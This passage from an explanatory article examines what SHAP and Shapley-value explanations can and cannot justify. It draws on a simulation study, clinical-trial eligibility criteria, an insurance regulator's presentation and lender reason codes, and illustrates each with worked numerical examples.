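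Wang and colleagues tested how often such conclusions would be right by simulating datasets from known rules, training models on them and explaining the models. To test direction, they changed one feature while holding the others fixed and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. This is more generous than relying on the sign of a single SHAP value, which can be negative even when raising the feature would raise the output. To test strength, they compared the explanations' ranking of the features with the true order of importance.

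The explanations often matched the truth fairly well on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted accurately. Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for a reliable match but not sufficient. Correlation between features reduced the match most, while other kinds of complexity in the data had little practical effect. If x1 and x2 are nearly identical and only x2 affects the outcome, a model can use x1 and predict almost as well as if it used x2. Marginal SHAP would then correctly attribute the model's predictions to x1.

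Wang and colleagues present this as a test of inferences from model to data, but it is also a test of causal inference, because their true direction is the effect of changing one feature in the process that generates the outcome. In the example with x1 and x2, x1 is strongly associated with the outcome in the data, yet giving it credit would count as an error. A researcher who claims only an association therefore has a better case than these results suggest. The test is appropriate for a manager who wants to know which feature to change, because that is a causal question.

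Wang and colleagues also found that when equally accurate models gave similar explanations, those explanations were more likely to match the truth, especially on the ranking of features. Agreement in the models' predictions was less informative. Disagreement between explanations is therefore a useful warning sign, but this check can't detect a cause that nobody recorded. In the savings example, the explanations of every accurate model would attribute importance to the account. They recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

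### Eligibility criteria in clinical trials

The Trial Pathfinder framework applies Shapley values to the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes how researchers used patient records to emulate completed lung-cancer trials under different combinations of criteria. The criteria are the players, and the payoff is the hazard ratio for survival, which is the death rate under the treatment divided by the rate under the alternative. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

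The researchers concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes this as an example of an unreliable inference. Its theorems don't directly cover this case, because they assume features that take many values, while a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But a criterion's effects can still cancel out, as in this invented trial with two possible criteria.

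| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

Criterion A lowers the ratio by 0.10 when applied first and raises it by 0.10 when applied after B, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both would lower the ratio from 0.90 to 0.80.

This example shows that the inference is invalid, but the lung-cancer conclusion may still be right. The researchers also calculated hazard ratios directly under relaxed criteria. The pool of eligible patients more than doubled, and the ratio changed by only 0.05 on average. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a lung-cancer simulation as finding that hazard ratios varied little across combinations of criteria. Such small variation is better evidence than a near-zero Shapley value, because if every combination gives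 a ratio within 0.05 of every other, dropping a criterion can't change the ratio by more than 0.05.

Later researchers have used the sign of the Shapley value to choose criteria. *Data-driven trial design* keeps only criteria with values below 0. This leaves 10 criteria for an asthma trial and 9 for a trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the paper calls both sets optimal. In the two-criterion example, this rule would drop both A, whose value is 0, and B, whose value is 0.10. The resulting ratio would be 0.80, although applying A alone gives 0.70.

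The asthma and lung-disease researchers recalculated the treatment effects with the criteria they had chosen, and the estimates differed from those of the original trials by less than 10 per cent. This supports the claim that the new criteria give similar results, but not that they are the best possible set. The researchers also assessed whether the effects were causal, using a kind of evidence that Shapley values can't provide. They estimated that, to explain the effects, an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome by more than fivefold for asthma and more than fourfold for the other disease.

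### Reasons for insurers and lenders

Insurance regulators also face the question of what SHAP can be used to justify. Sheh (2026) discussed it in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a presentation to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators. He spoke in a personal capacity, so his slides are not an official position.

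Sheh lists purposes that an explanation might serve, including regulatory compliance, finding faults, assigning blame and informing the people affected. He advises regulators to decide on a purpose before choosing a method, and to ask whether that purpose requires knowledge of causes. He classifies SHAP as a "post-hoc rationalization", an explanation that fits the model's observed behaviour but isn't meant to represent the underlying reason. He adds that it justifies one output and doesn't predict what the model will do after a small change. On this view, a regulator shouldn't accept SHAP values as evidence for the change claim or the mechanism claim.

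He warns mainly about off-distribution inputs. If an insurer's model uses age and height, marginal SHAP explains its output for a one-year-old partly by running the model on one-year-olds of every height in the data. A six-foot one-year-old gets more weight than a two-foot one because six feet is the more common height in the data.

One of the slides wrongly states that the Shapley formula gives larger groups more weight than smaller ones. When Sheh calculates one paddler's share in his own example of three people paddling a kayak, he gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty boat, 1/3 to the other two paddlers together, and 1/6 to each of those two alone. A regulator who relied on the slide might wrongly assume that SHAP gives most weight to hypothetical customers who closely resemble the real one.

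Companies may turn attributions into short sentences called reason codes. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included them in their interface to mirror real compliance requirements, and give the example "Age value of 70 is high". This compares the customer's age with other people's. A reader can't tell from it whether her age raised or lowered the score, or what would have happened at another age.

Even a clearer reason code can mislead someone who wants to change the decision. Suppose the lender with the score 10·x1 + 10·x1·x2 requires 15 points and refuses an applicant who has neither a job nor savings. With an applicant who has both as the baseline, her SHAP values are −15 for the job and −5 for the savings, so the lender gives "no steady job" as the main reason. This accurately reflects how SHAP divides the 20-point gap between the two applicants' scores. But if she finds a job and still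 has no savings, her score rises only to 10 and the lender refuses her again. Running the model on the changes she could make would show that she needs both.
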